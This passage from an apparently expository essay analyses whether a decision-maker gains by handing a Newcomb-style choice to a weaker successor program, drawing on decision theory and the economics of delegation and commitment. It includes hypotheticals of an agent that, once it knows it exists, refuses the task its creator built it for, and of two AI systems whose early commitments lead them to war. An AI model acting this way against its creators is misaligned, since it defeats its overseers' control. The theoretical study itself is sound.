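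A parent that can't simulate S has the same difficulty. Suppose it knows whether the box is full and thinks a candidate will one-box with probability *p*. The expected payoff from that candidate is $1,001,000 − $1,000 × *p* if the box is full and $1,000 − $1,000 × *p* if it is empty. In both cases the parent does best with the lowest *p*, so it looks for the program that seems most likely to two-box.

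Keeping the forecast out of K isn't always enough either. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor a causal agent would write if it expected that successor to face Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if the predictor examines it directly, but takes both if the predictor examined the parent and inferred what the successor would be like.

For example, suppose one predictor reads the parent at noon, the parent writes S at one o'clock, and another predictor reads S at two. The parent writes a program that one-boxes against the second predictor, whose forecast the parent can still affect, and two-boxes against the first. By causal standards, this exception for the first predictor gains $1,000 and loses nothing, because that forecast is already fixed. One could object that the exception loses money, since the first predictor would have filled the box if it had foreseen a successor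 that always one-boxes.

Neither the parent nor S knows the first predictor's forecast here. S inherits the parent's view that any forecast made from information about the parent before one o'clock is out of its control. According to Arbital, any agents that S creates will use the same cut-off.

### Instructions and later inputs

Suppose instead that an updateless parent picks S in time, without knowing the forecast, and wants S to reason its way to taking one box. The parent could still give S a way to find out the forecast.

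The parent might pass its knowledge to S through the constants and instructions it writes into S's code. Suppose that simulating Dai's predictor takes 10^100 steps and S can run for 10^90. The parent has proved a theorem that shortens such simulations to 10^80 steps, and includes it in S as general mathematics. Neither K nor S's code contains the forecast, but S can now compute it and will then two-box. A time limit can have the same effect if the parent sets it too high.

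The limit also has to cover any program that S can start. Demski noted that if the early stage of an agent can choose any program, that program could recreate the agent. Most of the interesting policies Demski had in mind needed little computation of their own, so a limit on their running time seemed natural, but Demski did not specify one.

Once the parent knows the forecast, even a small choice can pass it on, because the forecast is a single bit. For example, the parent could give S an even-numbered time limit if the box is full and an odd-numbered one if it is empty. If S knows this rule, it can read the forecast from its own code.

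Inputs that arrive after the handover can also reveal the forecast, but their effect depends on their form. If someone tells S that the box is full, S sets this aside as an observation and still takes one box. But if the parent sends a short proof of the forecast, S can check it and will then reason from the forecast. Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding one, so S may be able to verify a forecast that it could never have worked out itself.

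One precaution is to put S out of reach. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a negotiator who sends an offer by messenger and makes sure the messenger is too far away to receive new instructions before time runs out. More generally, being unable to receive messages can help a bargainer, provided the other side knows this.

The parent does not need to block every message, because an input is harmful only if S's rule responds to it in the wrong way. Under policy selection, for example, the later stage may know the forecast and still take one box.

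### The parent's power to overrule

Even if S learns nothing, the parent may learn the forecast and take the decision back. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* gives the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happier without the test. But if the pupils expect her to cancel it, they may not study.

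Once the box is full, the parent is in the same position as the teacher. The predictor has already filled the box because it expected S to take only one, so the parent would gain another $1,000 by cancelling the arrangement.

Giving S a right to refuse may not help if the parent can pay it to change its mind. Suppose S gets $100 for taking one box. The parent can offer it $200 to take both, which makes S $100 and the parent $900 better off. A predictor that foresees this deal leaves the box empty.

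### What S can infer from being built

S may also learn something from the fact that it is running. Demski illustrates this with an agent whose creator wants flowers planted. The creator gives the agent arbitrary goals, examines its code carefully, and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting is bad for the agent's goals, but never having existed would be worse.

Suppose the agent values existing at 100 and not existing at 0, and planting reduces its payoff by 10. Before the agent knows whether it exists, a policy of planting is worth 90 and a policy of not planting is worth 0, because the creator would never run an agent that wouldn't plant. Once the agent knows that it exists, planting gives it 90 and not planting gives it 100, so it refuses to plant. The creator foresees this and never runs it.

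Demski compares this to the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, with the agent's existence in place of a full box. Policy selection works only while the agent is still considering worlds in which nobody created it. An agent could infer that it exists from axioms about itself or from sensory input, and it might seem reasonable to give it either. If it can make that inference before it chooses a policy, policy selection fails.

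A successor in Newcomb's problem could similarly reason that its parent built it to take one box, that the predictor saw this, and that the opaque box must therefore be full. If the successor then treats the full box as a fact that doesn't depend on its choice, it takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty. Being slow doesn't protect the successor, because the argument takes only three steps and no simulation.

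The mistake is to treat the full box as fixed. The parent and the predictor expected one-boxing because of how S reasons, so if S reasons its way to two boxes, the premise that they expected one-boxing is probably false. If S takes this link into account, it can know why its parent built it and still take one box. The case is harder if the parent activates S only after finding that the box is full, because S can then infer the forecast from being active, without assuming anything about its own choice.

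S may also be wrong to assume that it is the real successor, because it could be the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies generalisations of this idea, which is behind Neal's argument. Even a causal S that wants the real successor to have the money should one-box if it thinks the probability that it is the simulation is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

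The same doubt could make Demski's agent plant flowers if the creator examined its code by running it. The doubt wouldn't help against a creator that only read the code.

### What the predictor has to see

A parent could avoid all these problems and still find an empty box, because the predictor cannot know what the parent has done. Economists who study delegation have worked on the similar question of when it helps to have someone else negotiate for you.

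Schelling considers a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer sends a representative whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months. If the seller knows all this and hasn't made a commitment of their own, they have to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller doesn't know, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing.

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) comes closer to the idea of a weak successor. A firm can hand the debts it is owed to a collecting agency so that it is unavailable to hear the debtors' pleas. Schelling adds that it may be rational "to select irrational partners or agents". But choosing a less rational agent helps only if the other side can tell that the agent is less rational.

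Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asks whether a contract with a representative can work as a commitment when the other side can't see it. In terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes (those in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone), it can't if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of getting a representative to do the job, and that the client and representative have the same preferences over income and effort. Secret contracts may still work as commitments when these conditions fail.

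In another case, the other side can see that someone has hired a representative but can't see the terms. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a game in which player 1 makes player 2 a low or a high offer. If player 2 accepts a low offer, player 1 gets $5 and player 2 gets $1. If player 2 accepts a high offer, these amounts are reversed, and if player 2 refuses, neither gets anything. When both play without representatives, player 1 makes the low offer and player 2 accepts.

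Player 2 can instead hire a tough representative, who earns a fee only by refusing low offers or accepting high ones. If player 1 can read the contract, player 1 makes a high offer, and player 2 gets $5 minus the cost of hiring. This is better than the $1 from accepting a low offer if hiring costs less than $4. If player 1 can't read the contract, a low offer earns player 1 $5 only if the representative is weak, while a high offer always earns player 1 $1, so player 1 should offer high if the chance of a tough representative is above 80%.

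Koçkesen and Ok argue that player 1 has good reason to be this confident. A weak representative would accept the same $1 that player 2 could have accepted without paying anyone, so player 2 would gain nothing by hiring one. If player 1 reasons this way, hiring a representative works as a commitment even when the contract is secret.

This argument fails for a predictor that sees the handover but not S's code. The predictor might likewise reason that a parent intending to take both boxes could have done so itself, so a parent that hands over must have picked a one-boxer. In the bargaining game, player 2 has no reason to exploit this inference, because a weak representative and a tough one both accept a high offer. In Newcomb's problem, if handing over to any program got the box filled, the parent would hand over to a two-boxer and get another $1,000. The predictor therefore has to read S, or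 know the parent well enough to work out which S it will pick.

Seeing S imperfectly may also cause trouble. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the second player's view of the first player's move removes the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain why. If the second player is certain that the first has made the committing move, they will dismiss any signal to the contrary as an error, so the first player can secretly do something else. In Huck and Müller's game, this raises the first player's payoff from 4.80 to 6.40, so the commitment isn't stable.

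This result depends on players never choosing at random. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that if players may randomise, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to full commitment when the noise is small. Huck and Müller's experiments fit this finding better than Bagwell's conclusion. In the last of five rounds, 19 of 20 first movers chose the committing move when the signal was wrong 1% of the time, and 14 of 20 did when it was wrong 10% of the time.

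Newcomb's predictor is easier to deal with if it acts on whatever it reads. Even with a 1% error rate, choosing a one-boxing successor raises the probability of a full box from 0.01 to 0.99. Bagwell's problem returns if the predictor has firm views about what a sensible parent would do and dismisses any contrary reading of S as an error.

### Staying uninformed

Economists have also asked whether ignorance can stop a client from undoing a commitment. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, point out that delegation has no value as a commitment if the contract can cover everything that happens and the client and representative can freely change it at any point. In that case, the representative will always do what suits the client at that moment.

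Some of the value can return if the client can't see what the other player did. Gerratana and Koçkesen show this in a bargaining game where accepting a low offer brings in 1, accepting a high offer brings in 2, and refusing brings in nothing. The representative keeps what comes in but pays the client 2 for accepting either offer and 0.5 for refusing.

After a low offer, the representative would end up with −1 by accepting and −0.5 by refusing, so it refuses. The client and the representative could both gain if they agreed on a smaller payment and the representative accepted the offer. But the client can't see whether the offer was low, and the representative would like to pay less after a high offer too. In the equilibrium that Gerratana and Koçkesen describe, the client assumes that the offer was high and insists on the full 2. The representative therefore keeps refusing low offers, and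 the other player makes a high one.

In their second example, the commitment fails even if the client is ignorant of the other player's move. The representative can offer a new payment that leaves the client better off whatever that move was, so the client accepts.

A causal parent is like this second client. It prefers two boxes whatever the forecast is, so it overrules S without having to learn the forecast. An updateless parent that still doesn't know the forecast thinks overruling S would make an empty box more likely, so it leaves S alone. The updateless parent's ignorance therefore matters as much as S's, and it must not learn the forecast until S has taken the box.

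*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) reaches a related conclusion about employers. If an employer can get information about a worker more easily, it may find it harder to commit to threats, and the worker's incentives may weaken. As *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) summarizes Crémer's model, the employer can learn about the worker's natural ability after the first period of effort. An employer that doesn't look can more credibly punish poor results, so the worker tries harder.

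Dewatripont and Maskin also ask whether people can credibly choose not to observe something. They think it may be possible when monitoring has to start early. An owner who doesn't send anyone to watch an investment being made may have no way to find out later how much the manager spent.

### How far the comparison with economics goes

A parent that has the predictor's source code can't stay ignorant of the forecast just by not sending an observer, because it can work out the forecast by running the code. It could delete the code or give up its spare computing power, but it might still deduce the forecast through a short argument.

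The economic results concern incentives and what people can observe. They don't cover facts that someone learns only by thinking for longer, because the players in these models have already worked out whatever follows from what they know. A contract usually makes a representative useful by changing what the representative wants, but S may want exactly the same money as its parent and differ only in how much it has computed.

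Newcomb's predictor also differs from the seller of a house, who wants a high price and responds to the buyer's commitment in order to get one. The predictor isn't trying to keep the million, can't be bribed, and doesn't try to commit itself before the parent does. The economics of bargaining can therefore help us work out whether the predictor can see the handover and whether the parent can undo it, but not which calculations the parent can safely finish before it picks S.

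### A leak-proof handover

We can test a handover for leaks by altering the forecast. This reverses the test proposed earlier for telling a predictor from a fixed response, which altered the agent's early steps to see whether the forecast changed. We run the parent and S with their knowledge of how the predictor works intact, but insert a false result wherever either would learn the forecast, whether from a calculation, a message or the fact that S is running. If this changes which boxes are taken, the forecast has leaked.

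A handover that always ends in two-boxing passes this test but earns only $1,000. A good handover has to end in one-boxing and pass both tests, which means that the forecast depends on what S will do but S's choice never depends on the forecast.

If the successor S reasons for itself, the parent must pick S before learning the forecast and avoid giving S any shortcut to it. S's computing limit must include the programs it can call, and S must either receive no proofs of the forecast or follow a rule that ignores them. S also must not treat its own existence as independent proof that the box is full. The parent must be unable to overrule S, or must stay ignorant of the forecast and updateless until S has chosen. The predictor must be able to check all of this within M steps, since it has no reason to fill the box if the handover might leak the forecast to S.

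S's weakness meets only part of one of these demands, by preventing S from working out the forecast through a long calculation. The hard-coded one-boxer described earlier meets all the demands on S. The parent would still have to choose that program in time, show it to the predictor and be unable to replace it.

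## What a weaker successor costs in later decisions

Even a handover that leaks nothing can be a bad choice. If the successor stays in charge after opening the box, it makes every later decision with less computing power than its parent had, and its mistakes may eventually cost more than the million it won.

### How long the million lasts

The figures in this calculation are only illustrative. Suppose the predictor takes account of the handover with probability *q*, and leaves the box empty if it doesn't. The successor takes one box, so the handover earns $1,000,000 × *q* on average. In each of *n* later decisions, the successor then earns *L* dollars less than the parent would have. A parent that keeps the decision gets $1,000 from the boxes and has no such losses, so the handover pays when

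1,000,000*q* − *nL* > 1,000

With *q* = 1 and *L* = $500, the handoff breaks even at *n* = 1,998 decisions. A parent that makes ten decisions a day would reach that number in less than seven months.

| Chance that the predictor takes account of the handover | Break-even number of decisions at $5 each | Break-even number at $500 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 199,800 | 1,998 |
| 50% | 99,800 | 998 |
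| 10% | 19,800 | 198 |
| 1% | 1,800 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

The successor does better if it keeps meeting predictors of this kind, because it gains another $999,000 each time (with *q* = 1). If it loses $500 on each ordinary decision, its gains exceed its losses as long as it averages fewer than 1,998 ordinary decisions between predictors.

A weaker successor's losses may come all at once rather than gradually. A successor that matches its parent in 9,999 decisions out of 10,000 and loses $5 million in the other one loses $500 a decision on average. A parent that first tested it on 100 decisions would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

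*L* can also be negative. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* pointed out that an agent that thinks for longer may miss a chance to cooperate with others, or to exploit them, because it has become too hard to predict. In such a case, a simpler successor would do better than its parent.

### A million boxes

In Dai's problem with a million boxes, the predictor fills every box except the one it expects the agent to pick. This is about the worst problem a weak successor could face. *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* introduces it as more or less the opposite of the two-box variant.

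A parent that uses its 10^100 + 10^50 steps to make itself unpredictable picks the empty box about one time in a million, so it averages $999,999. A successor limited to 10^90 steps gets nothing, because the predictor can run the successor's whole program in a ten-billionth of its own 10^100 steps and empty the box the successor will pick. One such problem therefore costs the successor $999,999, which is $999 more than the handover gained.

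Choosing a somewhat stronger successor doesn't help. Suppose the same predictor, limited to 10^100 steps, sets both problems. If it can follow the successor's reasoning to the end, the successor wins the two-box problem and loses the million-box problem. If it can't, the results are reversed. To win both, the successor has to tell the problems apart, announce "one box" early in the two-box problem, and keep calculating in the million-box problem. It needs enough computing power to do all of this, so it can't be the weak program that the parent had in mind.

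Choosing at random would be an easier solution. Twenty tosses of a fair coin have 1,048,576 possible outcomes, enough to pick one box in a million (repeating all twenty tosses if the number is too high), and no amount of calculation would reveal the result in advance. But Dai's agents are programs, and any predictor that can run a program with no source of randomness can predict what it will do. A successor hard-coded to give a fixed answer, which did so well with two boxes, is the easiest to predict.

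### Choosing early without choosing badly

Under policy selection, where an early stage of the agent chooses how a later stage will use its beliefs, the agent doesn't have to give up computing power permanently. Its later losses come instead from choosing a policy with poor information. How poor the information is depends on *f*, the function that sets the day on which the agent picks its policy.

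Suppose, again only for illustration, that the agent's beliefs become sensible on day 1,000.

| Function | Day of the choice in problem 1,000,000 | First problem in which the choice falls on day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of *n* | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Logarithm of *n*, to base 2 | 19 | 2^1000, a number with 302 digits |
| Logarithm of that logarithm | 4 | 2^(2^1000) |

With the square root, the agent makes its choice in problem 1,000,000 on day 1,000, and a predictor that stops on day 100 can't reproduce it. With the logarithm, the predictor can reproduce the choice, but the agent makes it with only the beliefs of day 19. No function makes the agent's choice in this problem both sensible and predictable. At best, the predictor will also get past day 1,000 in later problems.

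Demski considers this a real trade-off. An agent that wants to pay in counterfactual mugging when the logical coin is easy to compute has to "accept crazier possibilities". Suppose that on day 4 its market still assigns a 10% probability to a plainly false arithmetic statement. At the earlier stakes, a policy of paying looks worth 0.1 × $100 − 0.9 × $10 = $1, so the agent adopts it and loses $10 every time someone makes it such an offer.

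In an exchange with Kosoy, Demski contrasted this with a game in which the player who names the largest number wins. In that game, a player can always do better by naming a larger number, whereas an agent that makes *f* grow too slowly ends up worse off. Martín Soto, another writer on updatelessness, argues that no general stopping point exists.

A reader of Demski's post asked whether the agent could add another stage, in which an even earlier state of the market decides how the early stage should choose a policy for the late one. With the logarithm and a million problems, the market on day 4 would decide how the market on day 19 should choose. This could work if the day 4 market only had to recognise that it should defer to the day 19 market, but recognising this requires it to judge the quality of its own beliefs, which it may do badly so early.

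Choosing a policy early is also harder than choosing an action later. An agent with two possible actions and ten unknown yes-or-no facts could face 1,024 situations, so it has 2^1024 policies to choose from. Once it knows the facts, it compares only two actions. Ideally, its early beliefs would cover everything it might later work out, so that the policy that looked best early would also respond well to the later results. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* reports that nobody has found such beliefs.

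To handle a series of decisions, Demski would have the agent select one policy for the whole series. The policy takes in new observations and later beliefs as they arrive but doesn't change, so a bad choice of policy can affect many decisions. The policy might be able to compute what another policy would do and copy it when that looked better, but it might not. A weak successor that thinks afresh about each decision at least has a chance to notice that it has been losing money.

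### Problems that need the missing computation

An agent might avoid these losses by committing to an answer on one question while continuing to think about everything else. Alex Mennen proposed such an algorithm in 2016. The agent estimates the value of its options while it is still uncertain about the mathematics, and commits early to one-boxing. The predictor simulates the agent up to that point, then proves that it will one-box no matter what it computes afterwards.

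A commenter tested the idea with two amended versions of agent simulates predictor, in which the agent must do the long calculation. In the "simulation-output" version, the agent gets no money unless it prints a full simulation of the predictor before it says "one box" or "two boxes". In the "simulation-as-key" version, the simulation is the key to an encrypted description of the problem. The agent knows only that decrypting the description will reveal the rules, so it has to work out the forecast before it learns that there are any boxes.

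A weak successor does very badly in both versions. If it can't finish the simulation, it gets nothing in the first version, whichever boxes it names, and it never finds out what the second version is about. A hard-coded one-boxer also fails, since "one box" is only the last part of the required answer. In the first version, even a parent that did the whole calculation itself and then took both boxes would get $1,000.

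Mennen first answered that the agent could still commit to one-boxing and finish the simulation afterwards. In the encrypted version, the agent could use the simulation to understand the problem but refuse to use it when thinking about the predictor. The predictor couldn't simulate an agent that was simulating the predictor in full. But if the predictor could verify or assume that the agent would run the simulation correctly, it could skip to the decrypted problem and simulate the agent from there.

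The commenter still objected. In the first version, each of the agent's possible outputs is a simulation followed by "one box" or "two boxes". To prove that an output is worth more than nothing, the agent must first prove that the simulation in it is correct. So when it ought to commit to one-boxing, it doesn't yet know of any option that would earn it money. For the encrypted version, the commenter asked on what principle an agent should disregard conclusions it had already reached.

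Mennen conceded that the first version would require changing the algorithm. The agent would have to look for ways to divide its output into pieces, such as the simulation and the final words, and consider choosing each piece separately. It would have to do this soon enough for the predictor to follow, using a rule of thumb for which divisions to consider and how long to spend on each. Mennen didn't find this alarming, because the algorithm was meant to be simple and to behave correctly for good reasons, and other versions could be more general. Mennen had no good answer to the question about the encrypted version.

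Handing over the decision has the same problem in the encrypted version. By the time the parent can read the rules, it knows the forecast, and a parent that treats the forecast as fixed will pick a successor that takes both boxes. The parent could decide beforehand to decrypt every such problem and pass only the rules to a program that hasn't seen the simulation. That would win the million here, but the next encrypted problem might offer a prize for saying how many steps the predictor ran, and the successor wouldn't have that information.

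Mennen's algorithm may also go wrong in later decisions. Suppose the predictor uses stronger axioms than the agent, and the agent is almost certain that it will one-box if those axioms are consistent. When it considers two-boxing, it may conclude that the axioms must be inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, including that the agent one-boxes, so it may expect the box to be full and two-boxing to yield $1,001,000. If it thinks the box is more than 99.9% likely to be full when it two-boxes, it prefers two-boxing.

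Mennen had mentioned this possibility and came to think it was more serious than it had first seemed. The algorithm appeared to behave reasonably only if the agent didn't trust itself too much, and Mennen expected this to be terrible for problems involving a series of decisions. Suppose a plan pays $10,000 if the agent makes ten correct choices in a row, and the agent would in fact make all of them. If it gives itself only a 90% chance of getting each one right, it values the plan at about $3,487, so it would accept a safe $4,000 instead and end up with $6,000 less.

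### Handing over one decision

The simplest way to reduce the loss is to set *n* to zero, so that the successor chooses the boxes and the parent makes every other decision. This requires the parent to recognise the problem before it has worked out the forecast, and the parent will sometimes think it faces a predictor when it doesn't.

Such mistakes are usually cheap. If a false alarm costs $500 and a correct handover gains $999,000, the parent breaks even when only one alarm in 1,999 is real, so it should hand over even on slight suspicion. A false alarm costs much more if the decision turns out to be a problem with a million boxes. If every false alarm were of that kind, just over half of all alarms would have to be real for the policy to make money on average.

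The parent also has to leave the successor alone until it has chosen, which is harder for a parent that is still running at full power. A permanent handover to a weak program avoids that danger because nobody is left who could overrule it. So the two ways of doing it have opposite weaknesses, and a parent that trusts its own restraint has much less reason to pay for the permanent one. (With that much restraint, it may not need a successor at all.)

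### Letting the commitment expire

A commitment could also cover everything for a limited time. Kosoy thought an agent's precommitments would have to expire after a finite period. Demski still had a little hope for a theory without an arbitrary cut-off. Kosoy suggested the agent might be able to choose any finite cut-off as it went along.

Demski then listed some options for limiting the commitment. An agent could set a time limit when it makes the commitment, or name a time at which it will set one. It could also name an ordinal and then have to name a smaller one at every step, until it reaches zero and the commitment ends.

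Ordinals continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, is larger than every whole number, so an agent counting down from ω has to pick a whole number at the next step. If it picks 5,000, the commitment can last at most 5,000 more steps. An agent that starts at ω + 100 can count down for 100 steps before it has to pick the whole number, and by then it may have a better idea of how long it needs. Every countdown ends eventually, but the agent doesn't have to decide at the start when it will end.

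In a handover, this rule guarantees that the commitment ends but doesn't make it last, because the agent can go straight from ω + 100 to zero. A parent that learns the forecast at step 50 and treats it as fixed would do this and take both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. The commitment therefore also needs a minimum length, which the parent has to set before it learns the forecast.

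A fixed limit is safer if the parent knows roughly when the predictor will come. If it knows that the two-box problem will be one of the next 100 decisions, handing over all 100 costs at most 99 × $500 = $49,500 at the earlier rate, which is small compared with the million. If the parent has no idea when the predictor will come, it has to choose between a limit that may be too short and losses that may go on for years.

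Demski wanted to judge such schemes by whether they help an agent achieve low regret, which means earning nearly as much as it would have with the best available strategy. The alternative would be to define regret so that an agent falls short whenever it fails to make a useful commitment. Demski preferred the first approach because commitments would then be justified only if they helped the agent achieve low regret.

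### Keeping the computation in another program

Mennen suggested another repair for the simulation-output problem. To prove that it will print a correct simulation, an agent has to prove something about the reliability of its own reasoning, which formal systems are bad at. It could instead leave the simulation to a subroutine that is easier to model. The agent reasons about the boxes, the subroutine does the long calculation, and a simple program joins the two results.

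This reverses the usual handover, because the parent delegates the heavy computation and keeps the decision. The agent doesn't have to be weak in later problems, since it can call other subroutines there. But the subroutine's output contains the forecast, so the agent must not read it before choosing, and the predictor must be able to confirm that it won't. A program that only prints the simulation and then adds "one box" is easy to check. In the encrypted problem, the subroutine would have to give the agent the rules and nothing else, and the parent would have to decide what to withhold before it knew what the problem was.

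Like Kosoy's earlier learner, the agent in Kosoy's more recent work learns to leave spare computing power unused when it meets a predictor, but here that power sits in a separate "envelope", which a small core queries when it makes decisions. The predictor fills the box only if a weak analysis of the agent's state is enough to confirm that the agent will one-box.

This design is limited by the core, which the agent can't switch off. If even the core is too complicated for the predictor to analyse, the box stays empty. Kosoy accepts this on the grounds that there has to be some cut-off for what counts as a predictor. A simpler core would lower the cut-off, but the core also has to decide when a query is worthwhile, and a very simple one will make more mistakes about that.

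### When the other side hands over too

Newcomb's predictor has no stake in the outcome, but a rival who wants the same money can also hand its decision to a weaker successor. In the earlier bargaining game, a human gets $9 and a powerful predictor gets $1. Slepnev called this the "stupid winner paradox" because two superintelligences could presumably settle on $5 each. A reader of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* asked why the stronger player doesn't turn itself into an agent that always writes 9.

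It could, but so could the other player. Suppose two capable players would otherwise share the money equally, and each decides whether to hand over to such a program before seeing the other's choice.

| | The other keeps the decision | The other hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Player keeps the decision | $5 | $1 |
| Player hands over | $9 | $0 |

A player earns more on average by handing the decision to a weaker successor if the chance that the other player does the same is below 80%. When both hand over with exactly that probability, neither can gain by changing, and each gets $1.80 on average instead of $5.

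*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes two updateless agents that each try to fix a policy before the other does, while trying to understand how the other will respond. Demski calls this a "race to make the most uninformed decision". The agents have less and less time to choose among whole policies.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, extends the worry to any agents that care only about the consequences of their actions and not about how a situation arose. Such agents make threats they expect to work and give in to threats they believe, so each wants to commit first. Kokotajlo explains that "first" refers to the order in which agents think and learn about each other, regardless of clock time. In one example, two AI systems resolve early on to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later,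 they end up at war.

Yudkowsky replies that commitments win only against agents that give way to them. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. An opponent following the same rule against a program that always writes 9 would accept about 55% of the time, giving the program $4.95 on average. Handing the decision to that program would then be no better than keeping it, even against an opponent certain to have kept theirs.

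Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky agreed that the underlying problem was unsolved. The reply also can't undo a commitment that a rival has already made. Two players with different ideas of fairness will sometimes both get nothing.

Kokotajlo has since suggested that an agent could keep thinking but put off thinking in detail about what its rivals might do. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) likewise argued that an agent can resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it has made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the solution might work, though now only to keep a small overlap between two players' demands from growing into a disaster.

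## Whether an updateless agent would hand over and keep to it

Even if the benefits of a handover outweigh its later drawbacks, it must be the right choice under the parent's own decision theory, and both the parent and the successor must keep to it afterwards. An agent that is updateless only about observations and has nothing left to compute gains nothing from a successor.

### A policy written at the start

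Scott Garrabrant explained why in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the simple models where updatelessness has an exact definition, the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and it learns only by observing. So it can write out a table at the start with an action for every possible observation. In counterfactual mugging, the row for heads would be "pay the $10". Later versions of the agent just look up the right row. Garrabrant suggests viewing the agent at the beginning of time as the only agent there is.

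An updateless agent can't improve on its table by modifying itself, as Demski and colleagues showed in 2025. Suppose a robot plans to rewire its circuits with a soldering iron so that it will one-box later. It could instead go through the same motions without changing anything, and one-box anyway. The two plans look the same from outside, so if payoffs depend only on outward behavior, they earn the same, and the robot never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

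But the condition about outward behavior, called a fairness assumption, excludes the problems where using a successor seemed useful. Dai's two-box variant, for instance, rewards an early answer but not the same answer given late. An agent can therefore gain by changing how it reaches its answer, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### When the later stage understands more

Unlike observations, calculations make the later stages of an agent more capable than the first. A table covering 300 unknown yes-or-no results would need 2^300 rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The early agent can avoid writing out the table by choosing a program that will do the calculations and respond to the results, but then it has to put a program it doesn't understand in charge.

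Garrabrant calls this a problem of robust delegation, in which a limited agent tries to get a more powerful one to do its bidding. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI system. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the other, but may later lose it.

Garrabrant argues that an agent can be reflectively stable only if it has a single center of control throughout its life, so that its earlier and later selves never want conflicting things. This center must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the later agent must keep serving it despite having far more computing power.

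*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term Vingean reflection for the problem of trusting a future self that one can't predict. People do this all the time when they plan to some level of detail and leave the rest for later. Standard probability theory can't represent such trust, because a reasoner with no uncertainty about logic couldn't know that its future choice would be rational without also knowing what it would be.

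Attempts to model this kind of trust with formal proofs run into two difficulties. If an agent trusts its future self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning proves, it is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, which also causes the problem in Troll Bridge. If it trusts its future self without any reason, it can be consistent but may never get anything done, because each day it can leave a task for tomorrow, confident that its future self will do it.

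The first difficulty arises even when the successor is only as strong as its parent. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents* points out that a successor with its parent's axioms and methods of proof ought to deserve as much trust as the parent gives itself. But an agent that reasons within a standard logical system doesn't trust that system or any other of equal strength, let alone a stronger one.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegating to another agent is harder than approving one of its actions, because the delegating agent has to accept every judgment the other might make rather than just one. One way to avoid this requirement is to let the second agent prove theorems but never act. That resembles Mennen's suggestion of leaving the simulation to a subroutine, but it is the opposite of handing over the choice of boxes.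 *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies related limits on checking a proposed modification against the agent that would adopt it.

### Relying on a program that one can run

A strong parent can more easily check what a weak successor will do. If the successor always stops within 10^90 steps, a parent with more time can run it to the end and see which boxes it takes, so the parent doesn't need a proof that the successor reasons soundly in general.

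But the parent needs that time before the handover. If it hands over at step 1,000 to a program that will run for 10^90 steps, it can't have checked the program this way. At that moment the parent is the weaker party, much like the early stage in policy selection.

The parent could wait before handing over the decision. With Dai's numbers, it could test the successor on 1,000 versions of the problem in about 10^93 steps, and the predictor would still be following the parent's reasoning. But the longer the parent thinks, the more likely it is to find a short argument that reveals the predictor's forecast. A successor hard-coded to take one box avoids this risk, since both the parent and the predictor can check it almost immediately.

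Trust also fails differently in the two directions. An early agent that directs a stronger one benefits from all the later computation, but may direct it badly. A strong parent that relies on a weak successor can know exactly how the successor will behave and still regret losing the answers it is too weak to find.

### The son of an agent

Garrabrant uses "Son of X" to mean the agent that an agent of type X would turn itself into if it could. The example discussed earlier is Son of CDT, which a causal agent would create.

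Garrabrant found it unsatisfying to think about an agent X that will become a different agent. One has to work out what X will become and then what the new agent will do, rather than reasoning directly about what X will do. The reasons for liking X may also not apply to the new agent.

However, Garrabrant argued that handing over is how an agent becomes logically updateless. Suppose an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself. While it still has little power, it chooses the algorithm that it will run when it has more. The later agent is logically updateless because it follows a policy chosen before it did the harder calculations. It is also, by definition, the "son" of the early agent, meaning the successor that the early agent chose to become. The kind of son still depends on how the early agent makes decisions.

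Demski considered policy selection "not quite just a reformulation" of this idea, because the interesting policies mostly leave the thinking to the later state of the logical inductor.

A commenter on Garrabrant's argument asked why the son's opacity should matter. The commenter reasoned that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we have a problem whether or not it does. This is a good reply to the complaint about opacity, but it doesn't help if X predictably cares about too few possibilities when it replaces itself.

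Nesov objected that an agent that changes itself to do well in its future will ignore possibilities outside that future. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* illustrates this with a perfect predictor that tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor offers the agent $10. On heads, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the $10. A policy of refusing earns $500 on average, while accepting earns $5.

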